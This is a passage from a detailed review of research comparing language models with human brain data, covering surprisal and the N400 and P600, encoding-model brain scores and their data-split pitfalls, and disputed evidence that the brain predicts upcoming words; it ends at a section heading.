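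In *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, Michaelov and Bergen (2026) compared surprisals from Pythia models with N400 data from nine published studies and reading times from four datasets. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were tested at many points in training. The fit to reading times peaked after about two billion tokens of training and then declined, as Oh and Schuler had found. The fit to the N400 stayed poor until that point, then improved with larger models and longer training.

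This result appeared as a poster at a 2026 conference on the neurobiology of language. The abstract gives test statistics but not the size of the differences in fit, and a single paragraph is too little for readers to check the analysis. The work is better supported than most conference posters, though, because Michaelov and Levy cite an article of the same title in the *Journal of Memory and Language*. The reading-time finding also agrees with many other studies. The N400 finding has less support because it rests on one family of models. An earlier comparison of 43 transformers, *The more human-like the language model*, is at least compatible with it. In that comparison, the best predictors of the N400 were OPT-6.7B and GPT-J, which each have between 6 and 7 billion parameters.

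Michaelov and Bergen suggest that reading times depend on which words commonly follow one another, while the N400 depends more on meaning. Tests of the Pythia models support this, showing that they learned most of their simple next-word prediction in the first two billion tokens of training and then improved mainly at producing text that makes sense. The explanation also fits the short time readers spend on each word, which Michaelov and Levy emphasize.

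The fMRI results complicate this explanation, because fMRI also measures the brain's response, yet larger models fit it worse. One possible reason is that the texts differ. The reading-time and fMRI data come from stories, articles and other connected text, whereas the N400 data come largely from sentences that experimenters wrote to make a particular word more or less expected. Perhaps larger models fit responses to such sentences better and responses to ordinary prose worse, whatever researchers measure. Testing large models on N400 recordings from ordinary prose, such as those of Frank and colleagues, would help decide between these explanations.

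### Related words that nobody expects

The N400 is an imperfect measure of expectation because it also shrinks when a word is related in meaning to the preceding text. Likely next words are usually related to the text too, so experimenters need specially designed sentences to separate the two effects. In a 2019 German experiment, Francesca Delogu and colleagues had people read short stories about a man called John who opens a menu.

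| Opening | Is "menu" expected? | Is it related to the opening? | N400 | P600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John entered the restaurant | yes | yes | baseline | baseline |
| John left the restaurant | no | yes | no difference | larger |
| John entered the apartment | no | no | larger | larger, after a correction |

The word "menu" is strange after John has left the restaurant, but the N400 it produced was no larger than after he had just walked in. The correction in the last row is needed because a strong negative response can cancel out the positive one that follows it.

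Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, calculated surprisals for this and two similar experiments with three German language models. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, gave "menu" a clearly higher surprisal when John had left the restaurant, so it predicted an N400 effect that did not occur. The smallest, with 176 million, gave "menu" almost the same surprisal in both cases and so matched the readers' N400, but only because its probabilities hardly reflected that John had left.

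This is compatible with the finding that larger models fit the N400 better, despite the apparent conflict. Unexpected words are usually also unrelated to the text, and in those cases a better predictor will fit the N400 better. The menu experiment is unusual in separating expectation from relatedness.

There is evidence that models are also sensitive to relatedness. Michaelov and Bergen (2022), in *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, compared pairs of words that nobody had supplied in a cloze task, and the models gave the less related word higher surprisal. Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues, in *Strong Prediction*, argue that surprisal can explain several N400 effects that researchers had treated as separate. If relatedness makes a word more probable in text, surprisal already includes part of the effect of relatedness. But surprisal doesn't always explain the N400. In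 the menu experiment, the N400 did not reflect a difference in expectation that a good model should capture.

### The P600

Krieger and colleagues propose that the P600 may be a better measure of surprisal than the N400, because it responds to unexpected words whether or not they are related to the text. For *Retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) in expectation-based comprehension* (2021), Aurnhammer, Delogu and colleagues had people read German sentences in which somebody either sharpened or ate an axe. A clause in the middle mentioned either stacking wood, which is related to axes, or watching a film. Both the absurd verb and the unrelated clause increased the N400, but only the absurd verb increased the P600.

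The two larger models reproduced the main patterns in this experiment, but they also gave "axe" a higher surprisal after the clause about the film, and so predicted a small P600 difference that readers didn't show. In the experiment with the menu, none of the models adequately reproduced the corrected P600. But that test favours human judgments, because the correction reconstructs the P600 from people's ratings of how plausible each sentence was.

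In the third experiment, a story mentioned a tourist several times, and then somebody dismissed, weighed or signed the tourist. The N400 was the same for all three verbs, probably because the repetition had made the word easy to process. The P600 increased from "dismissed" to "weighed" to "signed". All three models gave "tourist" a higher surprisal after "weighed" and "signed" than after "dismissed", but the surprisals after "weighed" and "signed" were nearly the same.

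Despite these failures, surprisal was a statistically significant predictor in nearly every test of overall fit. The largest model's surprisal significantly predicted the N400 even in the tourist experiment, where there was no N400 effect. A study that reported only overall fit would have counted these results as successes.

Evidence from other recordings is mixed. Frank and colleagues found no relation between surprisal and the P600, but later studies with GPT models did, including in the same data. In *Distinct social-linguistic processing between humans and large audio-language models* (2025), surprisals from Qwen2-Audio, a model that processes speech, predicted the EEG response from 300 to 600 milliseconds but not from 600 to 1,000.

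Dividing surprisal may help if a single value cannot account for both the N400 and the P600. *Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) proposes that people interpret a sentence shallowly at first and then more deeply, and uses this idea to model the two responses together. After John leaves the restaurant, a shallow interpretation would make "menu" easy, and only a deeper one would make it strange. The proposal needs an independent way to determine the shallow interpretation, or researchers could choose whichever one fits the data.

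### Whether the brain activated the word beforehand

The N400 occurs after the word has appeared, so its link with surprisal is compatible with both pre-activation and easier integration. Frank and colleagues favour pre-activation because their models used little information about meaning and so seemed unlikely to measure how well a word's meaning fits its context. This argument is weaker for current models, which capture much more about meaning.

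The menu experiment shows why a small N400 doesn't prove that readers expected the word. A restaurant brings menus, waiters and tables to mind, so the meaning of "menu" may have been partly active before readers saw the word, even though they didn't expect John to open one outside. Or they may have connected the menu with the restaurant only when they saw the word.

Heilbron and colleagues tried to rule out integration by controlling in all their regressions for a measure of how hard each word was to integrate. Surprisal still improved the fit, but this rules out integration only to the extent that the measure captures it. They also found the effects throughout the stories, including where the next word was hard to guess. This is good evidence against the idea that listeners make only occasional, deliberate guesses, but not against integration, because listeners have to fit every word into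 the story.

When Nieuwland and colleagues repeated the experiment with "a" and "an", they found a strong N400 effect but no clear evidence that readers had activated the word's sound in advance.

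## Predicting brain activity from a model's internal states

Surprisal reduces a language model's response to a word to a single number, but each layer of the model represents every token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These lists are called contextual embeddings because they depend on the preceding text, so "bank" gets a different list after "river" than after "savings". Neuroscientists have found that contextual embeddings predict recordings of brain activity well, and some have concluded that the brain's language system works by predicting upcoming words.

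### From embeddings to a brain score

An encoding model is a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from features of what a person read or heard. To build one, researchers run the same text through a language model and save the embeddings from one layer. Each fMRI image reflects several words, so researchers add up or average the embeddings of several tokens, or keep only the last one. Many also include the embeddings of words heard two to eight seconds earlier, to allow for the delay in blood flow.

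They then fit a separate regression for each electrode or each voxel, a cube of brain tissue a few millimetres wide. The most common method, ridge regression, chooses the weights $w$ that minimize

$$\sum_i (y_i - x_i \cdot w)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the measured response to sentence $i$, and $x_i$ is the sentence's embedding. The second term penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because embeddings are long and brain datasets are small. GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, uses 1,600 numbers per token, while a typical experiment might include 384 sentences. With more weights than sentences, a regression without a penalty can usually fit its training data perfectly, including the noise.

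Researchers test the regression on held-out data. They correlate the predicted responses with the measured ones, then divide by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach. The ceiling is far below 1 because brain recordings are so noisy. Researchers can estimate it by predicting one participant's recordings from those of the others. If the correlation is 0.24 and the ceiling is 0.32, the brain score is 0.24 / 0.32 = 75%.

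### Forty-three models and three datasets

The most influential study of this kind, *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), tested 43 models on three existing datasets. It used only brain areas that responded more strongly to sentences than to strings of non-words.

| Dataset | Recording | People | Material | Noise ceiling | GPT2-XL's brain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
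| Passages | fMRI | 10 | 627 sentences in short passages, shown one sentence at a time | 0.32 | close to 100% |
| Sentences | ECoG | 5 | 52 eight-word sentences, shown one word at a time | 0.17 | close to 100% |
| Stories | fMRI | 5 | eight spoken stories of about five minutes each | 0.20 | 32% |

GPT2-XL had the best results overall. Earlier models had usually explained at most 30 to 50% of the predictable signal. With a ceiling of 0.32, a brain score of 100% means a correlation of 0.32, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the recordings. In the ECoG data, a score of 100% accounts for about 3%.

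Schrimpf and colleagues also found that models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. They measured next-word prediction on Wikipedia articles by training a simple readout on each model's final embeddings. The correlation was significant for the passages and the stories but not for the sentences. Performance on other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or follows from another, did not predict brain scores. The team concluded that the human language system is "optimized for predictive processing in the service of meaning extraction".

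Models with random parameters also did well. Untrained GPT2-XL reached an average brain score of about 51% across the three datasets. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the transformer design itself may resemble the brain, and compared the invention of the design to evolution and its training to a child's learning.

### How neighbouring sentences give away the answer

To calculate these scores, Schrimpf and colleagues fitted each regression to 80% of the data and tested it on the remaining 20%. They assigned sentences to the two sets without keeping passages together, so a regression could train on three sentences of a passage and be tested on the fourth. This is a shuffled split, whereas a contiguous split keeps each passage, sentence or story entirely in one set.

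Shuffled splits are a problem because brain responses recorded close together in time are similar, partly for reasons unrelated to language. In an invented example, a voxel gives these responses to three passages:

| Passage | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Volcanoes | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Violins | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

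Suppose the researchers hold out only the third sentence about bees. Averaging the other three bee sentences gives a prediction of 1.07, close to the true value of 1.0, without using any of the words. If they hold out the whole bee passage, averaging the other eight sentences gives −0.25, a poor prediction. A regression on GPT-2's embeddings can use the same shortcut. GPT-2 processes each sentence together with the earlier ones in its passage, so sentences from the same passage get similar embeddings.

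Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, measured how much this matters. They built features that contain no language. They represented each sentence as a list of zeros with a 1 at its own position, then blurred the 1s so that neighbouring sentences in a passage overlapped but sentences from different passages did not. With shuffled splits, these features predicted the passage data better than GPT2-XL did. They also accounted for 82% of the variance GPT2-XL explained in one of the two passage experiments and 63% in the other.

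The same five researchers extended the analysis in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi et al., 2026, *Nature Communications*). Under shuffled splits, they found no dataset in which GPT2-XL significantly beat the language-free features, however they combined the tokens and whether or not they penalized large weights. These features may still predict some activity that comes from language, because sentences in a passage share a topic. But shuffled splits are a poor test of how well a model represents words, because features that contain no words can do well on them.

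With contiguous splits, the language-free features score zero by design, because they contain nothing that carries over to a new passage. GPT2-XL's scores fell but stayed significantly above zero. In the passage data, its early and late layers scored highest with shuffled splits, while its middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. Many studies report only a model's best layer, so the choice of split can determine which part of the model they describe.

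Hadidi and colleagues then repeated the comparison between models, using 36 of the original 43 and several newer ones. With contiguous splits, models that predicted the next word better had higher brain scores only if the comparison included two models that give each word the same embedding in every context. Both predict words badly and have low brain scores, so they can create a correlation even if the other models show no trend. Among the contextual models, the correlation was not significant in any dataset. Of the many smaller comparisons the team ran, one was significant, for GPT-style models on the passages.

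GPT-style models, which use only the preceding words, also lost their apparent advantage over models such as RoBERTa, which use the words on both sides. Part of that advantage came from Schrimpf and colleagues' choice to represent each sentence by the embedding of its last token, which in the passage data is always a full stop. With this method, GPT-style models significantly beat models that use both sides in 51% of comparisons on the passages, even with contiguous splits. When Hadidi and colleagues averaged or summed the embeddings of all the tokens instead, this fell below 10%.

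### Position, length and single words

GPT2-XL still predicts brain activity when the test is fair. To find out what information those predictions depend on, Feghhi and colleagues started with very simple features and added more complex ones step by step. The table shows the share of variance in held-out responses that each set of features explained in the two passage experiments. These values are not divided by the noise ceiling.

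| Features | 384-sentence experiment | 243-sentence experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Sentence's position in its passage and number of words | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| The same, plus word embeddings that ignore context | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| The same, plus word senses and sentence structure | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| All of these, plus GPT2-XL | 3.2% | 4.5% |

Sentence position, sentence length and context-free word embeddings together predicted the responses better than GPT2-XL in the smaller experiment, but clearly worse in the larger one. These features accounted for 90% of the variance GPT2-XL explained in the smaller experiment and 81% in the larger one. Combining words in context, GPT2-XL's main advantage over older models, therefore contributes little to its score on these data.

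Hadidi and colleagues also found that, across all three datasets, position, the number of words and, for the passages, context-free word embeddings accounted for more than 80% of the variance GPT2-XL explained. Adding GPT2-XL to these features significantly improved predictions in about 3% of voxels for the passages, 5% of electrodes for the sentences and none of the brain regions for the stories. Feghhi and colleagues had already found that GPT2-XL predicted the story data no better than chance when they used contiguous train-test splits.

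Some of this may not be a flaw in the data. In the ECoG recordings, activity at many electrodes rises steadily from the first word of a sentence to the last, and the researchers who collected the data interpreted this as the brain building up the sentence's meaning. If they are right, a word's position predicts brain activity because it tracks real language processing. Even so, the results show that these datasets cannot separate a model's knowledge of meaning from its knowledge of where it is in a sentence.

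Position and length also explain the success of untrained models. Hadidi and colleagues found that these two features accounted for more than 98% of what an untrained GPT2-XL could predict in each dataset, and adding the untrained model to them did not significantly improve predictions anywhere. GPT-2's internal states contain information about position and length even before it has learned any English. The model adds a particular list of numbers to every token according to its position in the text. These lists are random before training, but sentences in the same place in different passages still get similar ones. Feghhi and colleagues also showed that one of the network's operations gives each token's numbers a slightly positive average, so adding up the numbers across tokens produces larger totals for longer sentences.

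### Larger datasets still show the link

In *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase called an earlier version of their paper "unequivocally correct" about certain methodological mistakes but worried that readers would take it as a case against encoding models in general. He checked studies by several other groups and found that they had used contiguous splits or tested on separate stories. As he points out, these studies include work by his own collaborators, such as the podcast study by Goldstein and colleagues.

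The published paper supports him on this point. Hadidi and colleagues found that most of the studies with shuffled splits reused the same three datasets as Schrimpf and colleagues. Of the 28 encoding studies they reviewed that used other datasets, only one had shuffled splits.

Nastase also argues that the link with next-word prediction may be real even if these datasets cannot show it. Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King found this link in 2022 using fMRI recordings from 100 people and MEG recordings from 95. The three disputed datasets come from 10, 5 and 5 people, and two of them use isolated sentences or short passages, which may give a language model little context to use.

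He suspects that the choice of brain areas matters too. Schrimpf and colleagues selected voxels that respond strongly to sentences in general, but an encoding model can only predict differences between sentences. A voxel that responds strongly to every sentence leaves little to predict, and activity in other areas may vary more with meaning.

Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three datasets and describe the wider evidence as mixed but leaning towards a positive link. They acknowledge that small datasets put large models at a disadvantage, because a regression with many features is more likely to fit noise.

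Model size also seems to matter. Zhuoqiao Hong and colleagues concluded in *eLife* in 2024 that models with billions of parameters match neural representations of language better than models with millions. Lin and Schuler's finding that surprisals from larger models predicted fMRI data worse doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because surprisal is one number per word, while the embeddings of larger models are usually longer and give the regression more predictors. A larger model can therefore estimate readers' expectations less accurately and still contain more information that is useful for predicting brain activity.

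### Useful features without a predictive brain

Even a real link between next-word prediction and brain scores may have another explanation. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, propose that predicting the next word is one of many tasks that teach a network generally useful facts about language, such as parts of speech, topics and who a pronoun refers to. On this view, a model that has learned many such facts will predict brain activity well whether or not the brain itself predicts the next word.

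They tested this on fMRI recordings from five people who each listened to about five hours of podcast stories, with separate stories for testing. They took 97 sets of features from language models, translation systems and programs that label grammatical categories. Across these sets, brain scores correlated with next-word prediction at 0.85, more strongly than Schrimpf and colleagues had found.

To measure how general each set of features was, the researchers compressed ordinary word embeddings into 20 numbers, chosen to predict that set as well as possible. They then tested how well those 20 numbers predicted the other sets. Using 20 numbers each time kept longer embeddings from scoring higher just because they contain more numbers. This measure of generality correlated with brain scores at 0.86, so it explained them as well as next-word prediction did.

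They also tested how well each set predicted the internal states of an English-to-German translation system, and this had a correlation of 0.78 with brain scores. The reasoning that led from next-word prediction to a predictive brain would also imply that English listeners understand stories by translating them into German, a language that none of the participants spoke fluently. Antonello and Huth argue that these correlations would probably appear whether or not the brain is predictive, and they do not claim to have disproved that it is. They have the same doubt about evidence from brain activity before a word is heard.

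Their other argument compares layers within a model. The last layers of GPT-2 are best at predicting the next word, but brain scores peak 60 to 80% of the way through the network and then drop sharply. In the smallest GPT-2, the ninth of twelve layers predicted brain activity best, and adding the last layer explained no further variance anywhere in the language-responsive areas. If some part of the brain represented its guesses about the next word as GPT-2 does, adding the last layer should have improved the prediction of activity there.

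This second argument is weaker, because the last layer's states are used to choose among tens of thousands of specific tokens. If the brain predicts the general meaning of what comes next, its activity might be more like that of a middle layer. Antonello and Huth consider this plausible but object that the claim would then be too vague to test. They also accept that fMRI may be too slow or too coarse to detect word-by-word predictions.

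Other evidence suggests that embeddings predict the brain for more than one reason. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva found that the models still predicted some activity in language areas after controlling for next-word prediction and information about individual words (*Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, 2022).

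### Where better prediction stops helping

If next-word prediction made language models similar to the brain, a model's brain scores should keep rising as its predictions improve. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five brain datasets, using eight Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each saved at 34 points during training.

They held out whole topics or stories, which halved the uncorrected scores of trained models on the passage data. From each model, they selected the 128 numbers that responded most selectively to sentences over strings of non-words, much as neuroscientists locate language areas in the brain. This also gave the regression the same number of features for every model. With that controlled, larger models did not reliably have higher brain scores.

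The brain scores hardly changed until the models had processed about 128 million tokens, then rose steeply and peaked between 2 and 8 billion. They levelled off or declined over the rest of training, which ended at 300 billion tokens. Better next-word prediction correlated with higher brain scores up to about 2 billion tokens, after which the correlation faded. In Michaelov and Bergen's study, Pythia's fit to reading times peaked at about the same point.

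The weakening correlation between text prediction and brain scores means that a model can become much better at predicting text without becoming better at predicting brain activity. This does not imply that better text prediction makes a model less like the brain, because nothing can correlate strongly with brain scores once they stop changing.

AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that brain scores depend mainly on knowledge of grammar. Results on two tests of grammatical knowledge followed the brain scores closely during training and levelled off at around 4 billion tokens. Results on tests of world knowledge and reasoning rose later and followed the brain scores less closely. Any ability that models acquire early would show much the same pattern, so this is only modest evidence that brain scores depend on grammar in particular.

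Differences between the brain's hemispheres provide some independent support. Early encoding studies predicted activity about equally well in both hemispheres, although language depends mostly on the left in most people. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs’ Representations* reports that the left hemisphere's expected advantage appears as models acquire grammatical competence.

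The models also remained well below the noise ceiling across the five datasets, unlike the near-perfect scores of 2021. This suggests that the 2021 scores were high in large part because of how the team had split the data.

### Harder controls

Feghhi and colleagues recommend comparing every brain score with those of simple, uninteresting features. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, goes much further with a procedure called L-PACT, which sets several separate requirements:

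- The model's features must predict brain activity better than basic features such as word timing, and better than a set of deliberately meaningless alternatives. These include random numbers that change as slowly as the real features, the model's own features shifted in time, and features from a text with its words in the wrong order.
- The pattern of scores across brain areas must resemble the pattern obtained when one brain recording predicts another.
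- Removing a particular kind of information from the model must lower the scores for the matching brain activity.
- The scores must come reasonably close to what brain recordings can predict about one another.

Jia applied this to three datasets of people listening to natural speech, two recorded with electrodes inside the head and one with MEG. None of the 146 combined comparisons met the requirements. Weaker standards would have given many positive results. For example, 196 of the 414 prediction tests beat the basic features, but none beat both those features and the best of the meaningless alternatives.

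Jia tested the procedure on artificial data with a known signal to check that it could detect a real similarity, and the data passed. Comparisons between brain recordings passed the test of patterns in one dataset but failed it in another, a set of ECoG recordings of people listening to a podcast. A language model's failure on that test in the podcast data is therefore weak evidence that the model differs from the brain, because the brain recordings failed it too.

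Other features of the design also make the negative result less informative. Only 35 of the 414 tests produced a positive correlation between predicted and measured activity, so most tests failed before the strict controls applied. Antonello and Huth, by contrast, obtained reliable predictions from many hours of recordings per person. Jia also required each model to beat the best of about eight meaningless alternatives, which is hard in noisy data because the best of eight will often score well by luck. The MEG dataset supplied 378 of the 414 tests. Jia limits the conclusion to the data and features tested.

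### Training a model to predict the brain badly

All of these studies compare existing models, which differ in many ways. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, instead modified the models themselves. They continued training small versions of BERT, which fills gaps in a text as RoBERTa does, and of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, which predict the next word. The goal was to keep the models good at predicting words while making their embeddings useless for predicting fMRI recordings of people reading. The recordings came from eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel and six reading stories from a radio programme.

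The researchers compared each altered model with one that went through the same training but with the brain scans in scrambled order, to control for any damage caused by the training method itself. They tested both models on more than 200 language tasks covering grammar, meaning, word formation, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. They included only cases in which the altered model's brain score had fallen significantly while its word prediction had not.

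The altered models did worse overall, most clearly on grammar and meaning. The evidence was weaker for GPT-2. The difference just missed significance with the Harry Potter data (p = 0.055), and results were mixed for the radio stories, where the training had removed less of the brain-related information. Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the brain better. These beat the comparison models in every setting, though in some settings the original models, without this extra training, did better than the brain-trained ones.

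Merlin and Toneva conclude that a model needs brain-like information to be good at language. A less surprising reading is that brain recordings reflect grammar and meaning, so removing everything useful for predicting them also removes some grammar and meaning. On either reading, two models can predict words about equally well and still differ in how well they predict the brain. This is evidence against next-word accuracy being the source of high brain scores, and it fits Antonello and Huth's account. The researchers measured word prediction only on held-out parts of the same stories, where a small loss of skill could go unnoticed, so testing on a wider range of texts would have made the evidence stronger.

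## Brain activity before a word is heard

The N400 follows a word, so it cannot settle whether the brain activated that word in advance, but earlier activity might. If recordings made before anyone says "kite" already carry information about "kite", the listener's brain seems to have predicted it. Several groups have reported such activity, but researchers disagree about where the information comes from.

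### Nine patients and a podcast

Goldstein and colleagues also used the podcast episode from their word-guessing experiment in a brain study. Nine patients with epilepsy listened to the half-hour episode while 1,339 electrodes on the surface of their brains recorded activity. The patients were asked only to listen, and the researchers didn't tell them that the study was about prediction. At each electrode, the team measured the strength of activity between 70 and 200 cycles per second, which reflects how much nearby neurons are firing.

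They then fitted a separate encoding model for each moment, in 25-millisecond steps, from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after. Each model was a regression that used the word's embedding to predict brain activity at that moment. Successful prediction of activity from before the word begins is called pre-onset encoding. The main test used GloVe embeddings, an older kind that gives a word the same numbers in every context.

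At 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere, the embeddings predicted activity better than chance from about 800 milliseconds before each word began, and predicted it best 150 to 200 milliseconds after. Filtering the recordings can spread activity backwards in time by at most 93 milliseconds, which is far too little to explain the early predictions.

Goldstein and colleagues also looked at words that GPT-2 failed to predict. For example, after "our story begins deep in the", GPT-2's most likely next word is "ocean", but the speaker says "rainforest". Before listeners heard such words, the embeddings of GPT-2's wrong predictions fitted their brain activity well, and afterwards the embeddings of the spoken words fitted it. The team took this as evidence that the early activity reflects what listeners expect, regardless of the word they then hear.

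Goldstein and colleagues (2022) concluded that the brain and models such as GPT-2 share three principles. Both continually predict the next word before it arrives, both compare that prediction with the actual word to calculate surprise, and both represent words in a way that depends on context. As evidence for the second principle, they found that brain activity before a word was stronger when GPT-2 was more confident, and that activity about 400 milliseconds after a word rose with the word's surprisal. As evidence for the third, GPT-2's contextual embeddings predicted brain activity better than GloVe embeddings did. This advantage disappeared when the team averaged each word's contextual embeddings over all its occurrences.

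The researchers do not claim that the brain carries out these computations as GPT-2 does, since a transformer processes many words in parallel and a listener hears them one at a time. The brain and GPT-2 are also only loosely similar in comparing a prediction with the actual word, because GPT-2 makes that comparison only during training. When it processes a finished transcript, the researchers calculate each word's surprisal.

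The principles of surprise and context would also hold for a listener who never predicts. An unexpected word can be harder to fit into the sentence after it is heard, and a listener uses context to understand "shot" differently in a bar and at a basketball game. The case for prediction therefore rests mainly on brain activity before the word is heard.

### Forecasts several words ahead

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, looked for predictions that reach further ahead. They used fMRI recordings of 304 people who listened to short stories for an average of 26 minutes. They first predicted brain activity from GPT-2's embedding of the current word, then added the embeddings of seven consecutive later words and measured how much the brain score improved.

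The improvement in brain scores was greatest, averaging 23%, when the last of the seven words was eight words ahead, or about three seconds at the speed of the stories. The best distance was slightly longer in frontal and parietal areas than in the temporal lobe, although the difference between one typical pair of areas was only about one word. Caucheteux and colleagues concluded that the brain makes predictions over several time spans at once, with the longest in the areas that handle the most abstract information.

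They then trained GPT-2 further to predict its own internal state for the word eight places ahead as well as the next word. This improved its brain scores in some frontal and parietal areas by a little over 2%, a small gain, but in the direction they expected.

### What "Liberty" reveals about "Statue"

A regression can produce pre-onset encoding even if the brain never predicts upcoming words, because neighbouring words carry information about each other. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) gives the example of "Statue of Liberty". Suppose a listener's brain responds only to the word it is hearing. The researcher, who has the whole transcript, uses the embedding of "Liberty" to predict brain activity two words earlier, when the listener heard "Statue". Because "Liberty" often follows "Statue of", the regression can learn to predict the activity for "Statue"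 from the embedding of "Liberty", even though the listener had not yet heard "Liberty".

A simplified case shows how large the effect can be. Let each embedding be a single number, $x_0$ for the coming word and $x_{-1}$ for the word before it. Let the activity during the earlier word, $y_{-1}$, depend only on $x_{-1}$, in a straight line with random noise. Then

$$\text{corr}(x_0, y_{-1}) = \text{corr}(x_0, x_{-1}) \times \text{corr}(x_{-1}, y_{-1})$$

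Suppose a brain responds only to the word being heard and does not predict the next one. If neighbouring words have a correlation of 0.4, and the brain's activity has a correlation of 0.3 with the word being heard, the activity will still have a correlation of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 with the next word.

Antonello calls pre-onset encoding that arises this way a mirage. The same reasoning weakens the fMRI evidence. Caucheteux and colleagues found that adding random embeddings did not improve brain scores, but adding later words generated by GPT-2 did, though less than adding the real ones. GPT-2 generates these words from the earlier text alone, so they may help either because the brain predicts similar words or because they give the regression a fuller summary of what the listener has already heard.

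### The same pattern in a sound recording

Inés Schönmann and three colleagues, in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (2026), tested whether two findings that others had treated as signs of prediction could have another explanation. The first is that a word's embedding predicts brain activity before the word begins, and the second is that it does so better when the word is easy to guess. The researchers first confirmed both in MEG recordings of three people who had each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. The advantage for words that a large GPT-2 model predicted correctly ranged from 17% to 46% across the three listeners.

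They then ran the same analysis on two "passive control systems", signals that contain the words but cannot predict them. One was the embeddings of the words being spoken, used in place of the brain activity. The other was the sound of the speech, described by its loudness and its energy in eight frequency bands.

| Signal | Does the coming word's embedding predict it? | Better for easily guessed words? |
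|---|---|---|
| MEG, three people, audiobook | yes | yes |
| MEG, 27 people, computer-generated speech | yes | not reliably |
| GloVe embeddings of the words being spoken | yes | yes |
| Sound of the audiobook | yes | yes |
| Sound of Goldstein and colleagues' podcast | yes | yes |
| Sound of the computer-generated speech | yes | no |

For computer-generated speech, the advantage for easily guessed words was missing from both the sound and the brain data, as one would expect if the brain data merely followed the structure of the speech. But each of the 27 people listened for only about an hour, so the MEG data may have been too sparse to show the advantage. The sound measurements were also cruder for this dataset because they included the silences between words.

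### Why removing the overlap does not work

Goldstein and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. In one control, they replaced the embeddings with a random list of numbers for each word, so that the lists for "Statue" and "Liberty" were unrelated. They also removed word pairs that occurred more than once, so that a regression could not memorize them. Pre-onset encoding remained after these changes.

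Schönmann and colleagues applied the control to the sound recordings, and pre-onset encoding remained there too. Each word still has its own random list, and words differ in what tends to come before them. Nouns often follow short words such as "the", "a" or "my". A regression can therefore learn that the sound before "dog" is usually brief, even if no pair of words repeats.

A stricter method is to remove from each embedding everything that the previous word's embedding can linearly predict. In "You know my methods", the researcher subtracts from the embedding of "methods" whatever the embedding of "my" predicts about it. After this step, a later word's embedding no longer predicted an earlier one's. But the cleaned embeddings still predicted the sound of the speech before the word, and still did so better for easily guessed words. The cleaned embedding of "methods" still identifies the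 word, and the sound before it is still that of "my". Cleaning the embeddings doesn't remove this connection from the signal, so the regression can learn it again.

Goldstein and colleagues had also shown that the embeddings of the previous and coming words together predicted pre-onset activity better than the previous word's embedding alone. This is not decisive either, because the coming word can carry information about earlier words to which the brain may still be responding. In "Statue of Liberty", for example, adding "Liberty" to "of" gives the regression information about "Statue".

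The same objection applies to GPT-2's wrong predictions. GPT-2 predicted "ocean" from the words "our story begins deep in the", so "ocean" carries information about those words and may fit the brain activity they caused. Once the listener hears the actual next word, "rainforest", the activity reflects that word. A brain that doesn't predict upcoming words could therefore show the same switch from "ocean" to "rainforest".

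The same problem affects newer evidence. *The Road Not Taken*, a 2025 preprint, reports recordings from electrodes on the brain during spontaneous conversation. The embeddings of several likely next words predicted activity before a word began, though the speaker never said most of them, and the average of these embeddings predicted it better than any single one. The preprint concludes that the brain activates many candidate words at once, which agrees with Wong and colleagues' view of prediction in reading. But a language model derives its list of likely words from the conversation so far, so the average of their embeddings is also a good summary of that conversation. Random embeddings gave the same result, but they also predicted the sound recordings in Schönmann and colleagues' study.

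A reviewer of Schönmann and colleagues' paper asked whether using the dependencies between words differs from prediction at all, since people learn such patterns and use them to anticipate what comes next. The team answered that encoding a stimulus differs from generating a prediction about it, as the sound recording shows. Their results show that pre-onset encoding is poor evidence of prediction, but they stress that they do not doubt that people predict.

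They propose that researchers accept pre-onset encoding as evidence only when it exceeds what a passive system shows. Their MEG data did not pass this test, and they think less noisy recordings from inside the skull might. The test can fail a brain that does predict, because a sound recording contains much less noise than a brain recording. In the simplified case, a sound recording might have a correlation of 0.9 with the word being spoken and so reach 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the next word before it starts. A brain that did predict might reach 0.2, well above the 0.12 expected from a passive brain, and still fail. A fairer comparison would divide each score from before a word starts by the score for the word being heard. This gives 0.4 for both passive systems and about 0.67 for the brain that predicts.

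### A code that changes when the word arrives

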